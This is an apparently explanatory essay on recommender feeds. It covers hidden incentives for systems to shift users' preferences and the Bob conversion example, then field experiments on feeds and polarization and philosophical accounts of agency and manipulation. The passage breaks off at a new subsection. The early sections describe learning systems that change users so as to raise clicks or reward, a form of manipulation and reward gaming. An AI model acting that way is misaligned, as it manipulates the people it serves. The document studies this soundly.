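In the worked example, suppose a short-sighted system usually shows A, because A gets more immediate clicks, but shows B one time in ten for variety. Each step then has a 0.02 chance of changing the user. After 50 steps, about 64% of users will have changed, and the system will show them mostly B because they now click on it. The system never took those later clicks into account when it chose B, even though the result looks like a plan to convert users.

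A system with an incentive may also fail to act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would find it given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner does it. Making a system short-sighted is one way to keep an incentive hidden.

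That protection can fail when a second process selects among short-sighted systems. Krueger and colleagues trained learners to predict two random numbers. The best guess was always zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one number made the other easier to predict next time. Learners trained in the ordinary way guessed close to zero. The researchers then trained large groups of learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these learners guessed above 0.5 for that number, which increased their immediate error but made the next prediction easier, even though each was still training on its immediate error.

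The researchers saw a similar effect in a simulated news feed, where showing users an article in the top position always increased their interest in its topic, whether or not they clicked on it. Users' interests shifted under every system, but faster and further when the researchers selected the best performers. Moving learners between environments, so that none benefited from changes it had caused, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news feed.

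Companies use a milder form of selection when they test several designs on real users and keep the best. If a design changes people in a way that raises engagement before the test ends, it is more likely to win, even if its ranker predicts only the next click. YouTube's agents speed up this kind of selection. But live tests compare far fewer designs than the simulations did, and many end before a slow change would affect the result.

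*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that a longer horizon does not always make things worse. It gives a system more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from doing so, but it can also take into account harms that appear later. Clickbait raises clicks today but makes people distrust the feed later, so a system with a short horizon may favour it while one with a long horizon avoids it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

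### Why natural drift is a difficult baseline

Whether a feed changed someone depends on what the person would have been like without it, because tastes also change as people grow older, move house or follow an election. Suppose politics rises from 20% to 35% of what someone reads during an election year. It might have risen to 30% with a random feed, 25% with a chronological feed and 22% without the app. The feed's effect is then 5, 10 or 13 percentage points, depending on the comparison.

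None of these comparisons is neutral. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues would ideally compare a person with a version of that person who could see and consider everything on the platform. No such person exists, so they use a random recommender instead, but random posts also influence people. Someone who leaves the app may still hear about its posts from friends.

Even a perfect measure of natural drift would not show which changes are good. A person might drift towards prejudice without any feed, or learn to enjoy chemistry because of one. Penalizing every departure from the baseline would discourage good influence as well as bad. Freezing people's tastes also has a drawback, because someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting a feed that suited their old interests.

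Carroll, Foote and colleagues illustrate the problem with a man called Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but once converted he would want it always to show them. If the system counts his satisfaction at each moment, converting him scores better from the third step on. If it counts only his initial wishes, it avoids converting him, but it would have an equally strong incentive to keep an existing conspiracy theorist from changing his mind.

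Researchers compared eight ways of deciding which version of a person's preferences should count. Each could either reward unwanted influence or make the system far too cautious. One of the cautious rules lets the system influence someone only if every version of that person would find the result at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, the system can satisfy this rule only by doing nothing.

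## How far feeds change beliefs: the experiments

Researchers can estimate a feed's average effect on beliefs by randomly assigning people to different feeds, though they can't observe what any one person would have believed with a different feed. If enough people take part, the groups start out similar in age, politics and other traits, so a clear difference between them later probably comes from the feeds.

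Many of the experiments measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually ask people to rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60. Other questions cover policies, candidates and events in the news.

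### How large an effect an experiment can detect

Researchers compare experiments that use different questions by expressing effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread within a group. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 SD moves a person from the middle of the group to above about 55% of it, and a shift of 0.03 SD moves them to above about 51%.

Small experiments can easily miss such shifts, because any two groups differ a little by chance. Researchers often want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. In a plain comparison of two equal groups, each group then needs

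n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people, where d is the effect in SD, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting an effect of 0.12 SD takes about 1,100 people per group, and detecting 0.03 SD takes about 17,400. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

Researchers need fewer participants if they also survey them before the experiment. Most differences in political feeling already exist by then, and researchers can subtract whatever the earlier answers predict. If those answers account for half of the variation, half as many participants are enough.

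A real effect may exist even when a result is not statistically significant. The confidence interval, a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well, shows how large that effect could be.

### The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Researchers at Meta and outside academics worked together on experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Three of the experiments changed people's feeds from 24 September to 23 December.

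In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed and left others with the usual ranking. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Those with the chronological feed saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less content that was uncivil and more from moderate friends. The chronological feed did not significantly change users' affective polarization or how divided they were on political issues. The samples were large enough to detect a change in affective polarization as small as about 0.032 SD.

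A companion experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. People's knowledge of the news fell by 0.07 SD, but their political opinions did not change detectably. Princeton's school of public affairs quotes the lead researcher, Andrew Guess, as finding "limited evidence" that either change affected people's politics outside the platforms (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues tested whether people become more extreme because their feeds keep showing them posts they agree with. Facebook's software estimated the political leaning of 23,377 participants and of the friends, pages and groups they saw. For half of the participants, the ranking system then gave a lower rank to everything from sources that shared their leaning, including posts unrelated to politics.

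Like-minded sources made up 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treatment group saw. On a typical day, that was 143 of 267 views for the control group and 92 of 255 for the treatment group. Sources from the other side replaced only part of this content, rising from 20.7% to 27.9%, while sources with no clear leaning rose from 25.6% to 35.9%. When people in the treatment group saw a like-minded post, they were more likely to react to it than people in the control group were.

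Nyhan and colleagues measured eight attitudes after the election, including affective polarization, the extremity of people's views and belief in false claims. None changed significantly. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The largest was 0.056 SD, towards voting and judging candidates more in line with one's ideology, whereas a critic of echo chambers would predict the opposite. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight attitudes.

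"Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing" offers several possible explanations for why seeing less like-minded content didn't measurably change people's political attitudes. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, and people also hear about politics from television and friends. Minds may be especially hard to change during a heated election. For ethical reasons, the experiment only reduced like-minded content, and increasing it might have had a larger effect.

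#### Facebook's emergency changes

During these experiments, Facebook made 63 temporary changes to its ranking, known as "break glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud and other harmful posts. A leaked congressional memo describes twelve of them. Jackson (2024), who helped write the memo, explains in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that one measure reduced a post's distribution in proportion to its estimated likelihood of containing hate speech or incitement. If software rated a post 60% likely to break the rules, the post would lose 60% of its distribution. Other measures demoted publishers with low scores for news quality and posts containing keywords about voter fraud.

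Facebook switched off the voter-fraud measure on 30 November and the hate-speech measures in early December, then restored them after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Some of the changes therefore applied during only part of the experiments.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argue that these changes undermine the chronological-feed study by altering the ranking its control group received. In that study, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election, probably because of the emergency changes.

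If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, then without them the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content would have been 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78% of the chronological feed's. It would still have been lower, but by about 22% instead of 41%. These figures are only a rough guide because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

According to Beckwith's summary of the reply (*Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al*, 2024), Guess and colleagues accepted that their control condition had changed and that this might limit how far the results apply elsewhere. They maintained that the study was valid because, as they had stated in the original paper, it compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time.

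The reply is a convincing defence of the comparison, but the study still doesn't prove that Facebook's normal ranking has no effect on attitudes, because the company had deliberately reduced hostile material in the feed that autumn. The criticism applies less to the experiment on like-minded sources, because both of its groups had ranked feeds and the emergency changes presumably affected both. Those changes would still have left less hostile material for the treatment to remove.

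### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments removed the algorithm from the feeds of people who had used it for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested what happens when the algorithm is turned on. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, they recruited Americans who used the platform at least several times a month. They randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed and paid them to stay on it. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

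Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so Gauthier and colleagues could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. In the table, positive numbers for attitudes mean a shift to the right.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All policy and news attitudes | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
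| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD (not significant) |
| Seeing investigations of Donald Trump as unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, about 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed. Yet switching did not make people identify more strongly with a party or feel colder towards the other party. The researchers suggest that party loyalties may be too fixed to change in seven weeks, while opinions about current events are easier to influence.

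#### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. For some participants, a browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. The algorithmic feed also had more posts from political activists and less than half as many from news organisations.

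People who saw these activists in the algorithmic feed sometimes followed them. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those not switched. Once someone follows an account, its posts appear in the chronological feed too. The researchers estimated that people who had been switched had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not.

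Turning the algorithm off therefore removes its new suggestions but leaves the accounts people already found through it. This could also explain the null result from Facebook's chronological feed. If years of ranking had shaped whom people followed, three months without it might change little.

#### How far the result extends

The people in the switched-on group had all chosen the chronological feed before the experiment, although the algorithmic feed was the default. On average, they were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news than other participants. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to make the groups match on such characteristics and found the same asymmetry. They could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For example, people who want more control over their feed may also respond differently to what an algorithm shows them. The experiment is therefore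 good evidence that the algorithm changed the views of people who had avoided it, but weaker evidence about its effect on the much larger group who had not.

The switched-on comparison was also fairly small, with groups of 626 and 580. The 95% confidence interval for the overall effect runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD, so the true effect could be as small as a third of the estimate or nearly twice it. The switched-off groups were three times as large, and their result makes a reversal of 0.12 SD unlikely. The shift seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to confirm this.

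The algorithm could have moved users to the right without X's owner intending it. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research finding that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the algorithm promoted whatever attracted attention, and that the most engaging political content in this setting happened to be conservative. In another country or year, the same objective might push people to the left.

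### Moving hostile posts up and down

An experiment on a whole algorithm changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that changed only one kind of content on X. A browser extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed, and a language model checked the political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about 10.6% of participants' feeds.

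The experiment took place before the 2024 US election and lasted ten days, with feeds left unchanged for the first three as a baseline. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in a trial that moved hostile posts far down the feed, and 529 were in a parallel trial that added hostile posts. Each trial had its own control group. Moving hostile posts down reduced exposure to them by 91%, while adding them increased exposure by 23%.

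The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The 95% confidence intervals were wide (0.15 to 4.06 degrees warmer and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees colder), but chance is a less likely explanation because the two effects went in opposite directions. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their use of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

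Piccardi and colleagues equate the size of the changes to three years or more of the national rise in affective polarization. The national rise has lasted for decades, but the researchers measured these changes after one week of treatment, so the comparison does not show whether they last. Surveys inside the feed also showed changes of four or five points out of 100 in anger and sadness, but these emotional changes had disappeared by the final survey.

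Some commentators see a direct conflict with the Meta studies, including one expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain who thinks the experiment challenges the finding from Facebook's chronological feed. The results are easier to reconcile if the type of content matters more than the method of ranking. A chronological feed contains whatever followed accounts post, including hostile remarks, while Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all hostile posts and changed nothing else.

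Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users how each post made them feel about the two political sides. Posts chosen by the engagement-based algorithm left people warmer towards their own side and colder towards the other than posts from the chronological feed did. The study measured reactions to single posts, so it does not show whether these feelings lasted.

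### Five alternative feeds over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether such effects hold over a longer period and on several platforms. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, recruited 9,386 people and changed their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. A browser extension gave each person either the usual ranking or one of five alternatives:

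- posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning moved up
- the same change, with insults and moral outrage also moved down
- political posts replaced by ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- political posts replaced by ones likely to interest people in both parties
- news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings added to the feed

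Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. On the thermometer, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt warmer towards the other side and partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Adding news reduced polarization by 0.044 SD, and promoting constructive posts while demoting outrage reduced it by 0.042 SD. The other three estimates were also reductions, but none was statistically significant on its own.

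However, Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly when the extension added news or posts that challenged stereotypes.

The polarization result barely reached significance, and it was one of ten outcomes the researchers had planned to test. If none of the feeds had any effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would still be about 40%. The consistent direction of the five estimates and the similar result from Piccardi and colleagues make the finding more believable. The evidence supports a small effect but doesn't establish its size as precisely 0.027.

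*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes a newer experiment on Bluesky, a platform that lets outsiders build their own feeds. The researchers assigned 2,000 American partisans to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a feed that gave less weight to politically extreme users. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that the engagement-based feed amplified contentious posts over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. The redesigned feed reduced this without making the platform less enjoyable. The researchers also wanted to know whether feeds distort people's sense of what others think. A person could keep the same opinions but come to believe the other side is far more hostile than it is.

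### Filter bubbles and video recommendations

The term "filter bubble" describes a feed that shows people more and more of what they already agree with. For a filter bubble to polarize someone, the ranking has to narrow what they see, and the narrower selection has to change what they think.

Researchers disagree about whether ranking narrows what people see on Facebook. An analysis of news links from 2020 concluded that the feed algorithm increased ideological segregation, meaning liberals and conservatives saw less of the same news. A letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), replied that the same evidence did not show an overall increase from ranking. Users also narrow what they see through the friends they choose and the pages they follow. Even so, Nyhan and colleagues found that only about a fifth of Facebook users got more than 75% of what they saw from like-minded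 sources.

Gauthier and colleagues summarise earlier studies of YouTube as finding little evidence of filter bubbles. A 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, used naturalistic experiments on YouTube recommendations to test whether a narrower selection changes opinions. It found limited effects from short exposure. Stray and colleagues group the paper with laboratory studies of simulated platforms and warn that such results may not carry over to ordinary use. A brief experiment can test whether slanted recommendations persuade people quickly, but not whether they would do so over years.

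People may be easier to influence while they are still forming a belief. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, published in 2026, describes a two-stage online experiment with US residents. Simple alternatives to engagement-driven content selection helped people form more accurate and less polarized beliefs. The experiment took place in a controlled setting, away from the friends, habits and party loyalties that surround a real feed.

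### What the content itself can do

Ranking can change beliefs only if some of the content it selects is persuasive. Chmel, Kim and colleagues measured persuasiveness more directly in *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) by getting people to follow particular video creators. They ran the experiment from August to December 2024 with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube.

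Participants in the main groups received recommendations for five creators. Some got progressive creators who mostly discuss politics, and others got progressive creators who mostly cover subjects like food or fashion and occasionally bring in politics. A comparison group got creators whose videos were almost entirely non-political. To get people to watch, the researchers offered some participants $20 for correctly answering questions about the creators in each of nine quizzes.

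Participants who were given quizzes watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator, or about 55 to 75 in total. Those assigned progressive creators of either kind moved to the left, typically by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. They also became about ten percentage points more likely to choose liberal causes over conservative ones when the researchers asked them where donations should go. The creators who rarely discussed politics had a similar effect on policy views with far fewer political videos, perhaps because viewers trusted them more. Chmel and colleagues found no increase in voting or protest.

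People assigned the non-political creators became more conservative. They spent about 10% more time on social media, although the political balance of their feeds did not noticeably change. Chmel and colleagues think the shift occurred because these mostly left-leaning young people spent more time in an online environment where conservative content was doing well. If so, a feed can change someone's politics through its general mix of posts, even when they aren't there for politics.

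The experiment shows that a few dozen videos can shift opinions about as much as seven weeks of X's algorithm. It doesn't show that a ranking system would have the same effect, because the quizzes gave people a financial incentive to concentrate, which a feed can't offer. On the other hand, people who follow a creator by choice may trust that creator more than people who are paid to follow one, which would make the effect larger.

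### What trials on individuals cannot measure

All of these experiments give people in the same society different feeds for a few weeks or months and compare them. Most of the participants have already used social media for years. Such comparisons could miss large effects in several ways.

Small effects may build up. Suppose a feed makes people 0.01 SD more hostile every six weeks, an effect too small for any of these experiments to detect. If nothing faded, the total after ten years would be about 0.87 SD. If half of the accumulated effect faded every six weeks, the total would never exceed 0.02 SD. Researchers could not tell these two cases apart with a six-week experiment. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their treatment worked differently on people who had joined Facebook earlier or later, but that is only indirect evidence about the effects of using Facebook for years.

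Feeds also change what people post. A Polish political party, for example, reported making its posts more negative after Facebook's 2018 feed change. An experiment that assigns individuals to different feeds misses any such change that also reaches its control group, as does a company's A/B test. Milli and colleagues call these "general equilibrium" effects and point out that the Facebook chronological-feed experiment could not measure them.

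Users also influence one another. Imagine that a ranking system makes its users 0.02 SD more hostile through the posts it shows them, and makes everyone another 0.08 SD more hostile through angrier conversations, speeches and news. A participant who receives a calmer feed escapes only the first effect, so the trial measures 0.02 SD. Changing the feed for the whole country could eventually reduce hostility by 0.10 SD.

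Effects of this kind do not necessarily mean that trials understate the harm feeds do. Creators might find new ways to provoke people under a ranking meant to be calmer, so a change that works for a thousand volunteers could fail when everyone receives it. Stray and colleagues expect the opposite for their own feeds, because less polarized people tend to share less polarizing posts and creators would have more reason to be constructive. They could not alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media, so their trial changed only part of what participants saw.

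### Small effects, or large ones that trials miss

The table compares four results with the smallest effect that a plain comparison of groups of the same size would detect 80% of the time.

| Experiment | People per group | Smallest effect reliably detected | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues: fewer like-minded sources | About 11,700 each | 0.04 SD | Within 0.03 SD of zero on seven of eight attitudes |
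| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched on | 626 and 580 | 0.16 SD | 0.12 SD on policy and news attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched off | 1,841 and 1,918 | 0.09 SD | 0.02 SD, not significant |
| Stray and colleagues: five alternative feeds | About 6,700 and 2,700 | 0.06 SD | 0.03 SD on affective polarization |

Both significant effects are too small for a plain comparison to detect reliably. The researchers found them by also using what they knew about participants beforehand. Without that information, an experiment the size of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge would detect an effect of 0.027 SD only about one time in five.

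Many researchers conclude that feeds have small effects on beliefs. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review in *Nature* by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), disputes three common views: that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarization, that the average user sees a lot of harmful content, and that algorithms are mostly to blame when people do see it. The review's conclusions fit the Facebook results well. They also fit the history of affective polarization in the US, which has been rising for about four decades, roughly half of them before Facebook existed. Between 1996 and 2012, it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet.

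People who hold this view have to explain why switching on X's algorithm changed people's opinions and why a week with fewer hostile posts made people warmer towards their political opponents. They could argue that X is unusually political, so the same ranking methods would matter less on other platforms. They could also argue that the effects are real but modest, and might fade.

Other researchers suspect that large effects exist and that trials on individuals are the wrong way to find them. They can point to the accounts people keep following after the algorithm is switched off, and to the incentives feeds give politicians. Some also cite experiments in which people left Facebook. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization, although the biggest change was in the news people remembered seeing, and direct measures of warmth towards the parties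 did not change significantly.

Defenders of this reading have to explain why polarization began to rise before social media and grew among people who were offline. They can argue that feeds changed the politicians and news outlets that offline people also follow. That may be true of recent years, but it can't account for a rise that started in the 1980s. It also makes the theory harder to test, since an effect that reaches everyone equally leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

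On present evidence, feeds can shift some political opinions modestly, particularly when they introduce people to new accounts or change how much hostility people see. These effects fall well short of the popular claim that what people see largely determines what they believe. The largest average effect from changing a real feed's algorithm was 0.12 standard deviations, and that change did not alter party loyalties. Slower effects on a whole society remain possible, but these trials have not measured any.

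Longer experiments with new users would help, because the algorithm has not yet influenced which accounts they follow. Researchers could also change the feeds of whole towns or groups of friends, so that people who influence one another receive the same treatment. A platform could do either with its existing software. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that outsiders can rarely intervene in a large platform's systems, and that companies have collaborated with only a few selected academics. Researchers have more freedom on open platforms such as Bluesky, but they would still have to find out whether the results apply to Facebook or TikTok.

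## What human agency is and how a feed could reduce it

A feed could reduce a person's agency without changing their opinions, for example by keeping them on an app for an hour when they meant to sleep. People also sometimes change their minds because a feed showed them a good argument, which doesn't reduce their agency. Experiments on beliefs therefore can't settle whether feeds reduce human agency.

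Agency is a person's capacity to form aims, reflect on them and act on them. Philosophers call a person autonomous, or self-governing, when that person exercises this capacity without some other force taking over. Everyone is influenced by something, so it is hard to say which influences take over and which just give a person something to consider. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Personal Autonomy* (2002), philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy but disagree about why.

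### Three accounts of self-government

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. On his account, a smoker who lights up while wishing to be free of the craving is not self-governing, but one who has an equally strong craving and doesn't object to it is. It doesn't matter where the desires came from or whether they are sensible. So someone who scrolls until 1 a.m. has lost some agency if they wish the urge would go away, but none if they are happy to scroll.

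John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask whether the process that produces an action responds to reasons. Someone who would put down the phone for a crying child, an early train or a dull video passes this test, but someone who would keep scrolling through all three fails it, even if they approve of their scrolling. Fischer and Ravizza developed the account to explain moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, they also require people to "own" the process, which involves seeing themselves as agents and accepting that others may fairly praise or blame them for what they do.

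Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), adds that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options. His best-known example is a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive, who can decide when to eat and sleep but nothing more important. Having many options isn't enough, because a choice among a hundred identical houses is hardly a choice. A feed with a million similar videos might not offer an adequate range for the same reason, although its users can also close the app.

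These accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same person. Suppose a student watches TikTok every evening because all her classmates talk about it. She would stop for an exam, so she responds to reasons. She wishes she didn't want to watch, so she fails Frankfurt's test. If she stopped watching, she would be left out of conversations, which Raz might consider a poor option.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

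Feeds can affect agency in several ways, and critics often call all of them manipulation. The table separates manipulation from other influences and from addiction, which is a condition of the person rather than an influence.

| Term | How it works | Example online |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Offers reasons that a person can assess | A post sets out the evidence for a vaccine |
| Nudge | Makes one choice easier or more noticeable and leaves the others open | An app suggests a daily time limit |
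| Coercion | Uses a threat to make the alternatives too costly | A manager threatens to fire staff who won't share the company's posts |
| Manipulation | Gets round a person's capacity for reflective choice | An advertiser targets teenagers when they feel worthless |
| Addiction | Makes it hard to carry out one's own decision to stop | Someone deletes an app and reinstalls it the same evening |

The advertising example is close to a real one. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of technology, discuss a leaked Facebook strategy document that said the company could tell when young people felt "stressed" or "a failure". They define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Advertising that used such moods would fit this definition, because a teenager would see the advertisement but not the reason for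 its timing.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) points out that this definition leaves out some obvious cases of manipulation, such as nagging and guilt trips, which the target can hardly fail to notice. One reply is that manipulators hide their intentions but not necessarily their methods.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein avoids the problem by defining manipulation as influence that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. In Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, he calls it "dark nudging" and says it exploits missing information or common biases, such as a focus on the short term. He also likes recommendation algorithms and is grateful when one suggests a new book on constitutional law. On this view, a feed manipulates people only when it exploits their biases or lack of information.

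The line between manipulation and nudging is hard to draw. More patients may choose an operation if a surgeon says 90% survive than if the surgeon says 10% die. Defenders of nudges reply that the surgeon has to describe the odds one way or the other, and defenders of feeds could likewise say that some post has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation responds with an example set in a crowded subway car. A man on his way to a job interview uses the crush to knock a rival out of the door. He is still to blame, even though passengers in the car can't avoid bumping into one another. Similarly, a platform has to rank posts somehow, but it doesn't have to rank them by what works on tired people.

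#### Whether manipulation needs an intention

The man on the subway is at fault because he meant to do it, and most definitions of manipulation assume someone who wants a result. A ranking system has an objective, but people disagree about whether it has intentions. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, describe a traditional view that computers only inherit the intentions of the people who make and run them, and a newer view that some programs are themselves goal-directed agents.

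The philosopher Michael Klenk offers a way to avoid the dispute by arguing that manipulation is a kind of carelessness, in which the manipulator tries to have an effect and doesn't care whether the method shows people any reasons. This describes an engagement-based feed fairly well. The company wants people to keep watching, and its system uses whatever holds their attention, be it a good explanation or an insult. Klenk's account still requires someone with an aim, but that person doesn't have to choose the method or even know about it.

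Something can reduce a person's agency without having any aims. Nicotine does this through addiction, which is a standard example of lost autonomy. So showing that nobody intended a feed's effects would count against a charge of manipulation, but it wouldn't show that users' agency is intact.

### The argument from clicks

The most common argument that feeds reduce agency concerns the data they learn from. It has five steps:

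1. Feeds choose posts mainly by predicting what people will do, such as click, reply or keep watching.
2. What people do in a feed is a poor guide to what they want on reflection.
3. Feeds therefore show people many posts that they would not choose on reflection.
4. People spend time on feeds that they would rather spend otherwise, and find it hard to stop.
5. People in that position have less agency.

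The description of feeds is accurate, and *Agentic AI* (2026) finds that platforms have converged on this method. Many platforms also survey users about individual posts and predict how users would answer, but they have far fewer survey answers than clicks to learn from.

#### What a click reveals

Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, imagines someone who skips one video and stops on the next for twelve seconds. They may have enjoyed the second video, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, hated it, or looked away because their spouse was talking. A system that records only the twelve seconds can't distinguish these cases. Brown compares this with the economist Amartya Sen's point that someone watching a smoker light up can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed.

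More data solves only part of this problem. Spouses interrupt at random, so their interruptions largely cancel out over thousands of videos. But a person who regrets every gossip video may still leave the same record as a person who loves them.

Likes and reposts are better evidence of people's values than replies are. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked American users of X about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. They then compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in the posts, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Posts that people liked or reposted matched their values moderately well, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 for Democrats and Republicans. Posts they replied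 to hardly matched at all (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), probably because people often reply to argue.

Under the August 2026 settings, X's formula gives a predicted reply ten times the weight of a predicted like, so it favours the less reliable signal. But the evidence on replies is thin. The researchers had 961 recorded actions from 149 people, and if replies made up the same share of these as of engagement overall (6.8%), the result rests on about 65 replies.

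#### What users say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* tests more directly whether feeds show people what they would choose. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

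Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets were also much angrier. So the claim that feeds show people what they don't want is false of this feed as a whole but has some support for its political content. Still, Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, and a preference of 0.06 standard deviations is small for a system that chooses posts for each person.

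The results were worse when Epstein and colleagues compared the values in posts on X with users' own. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well (0.30), but the values that the ranking promoted ran slightly against them (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a second study the ranking matched Republicans' values very slightly. But a mismatch doesn't show that users didn't want to see the posts. Someone who cares about nature, for example, may want to read a post by a person who plans to drain a marsh.

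Both studies compare a ranked feed with a feed of posts from accounts that people chose to follow. Following is a more deliberate act than pausing on a video, although the algorithm also influences whom people follow.

#### Time people would rather have back

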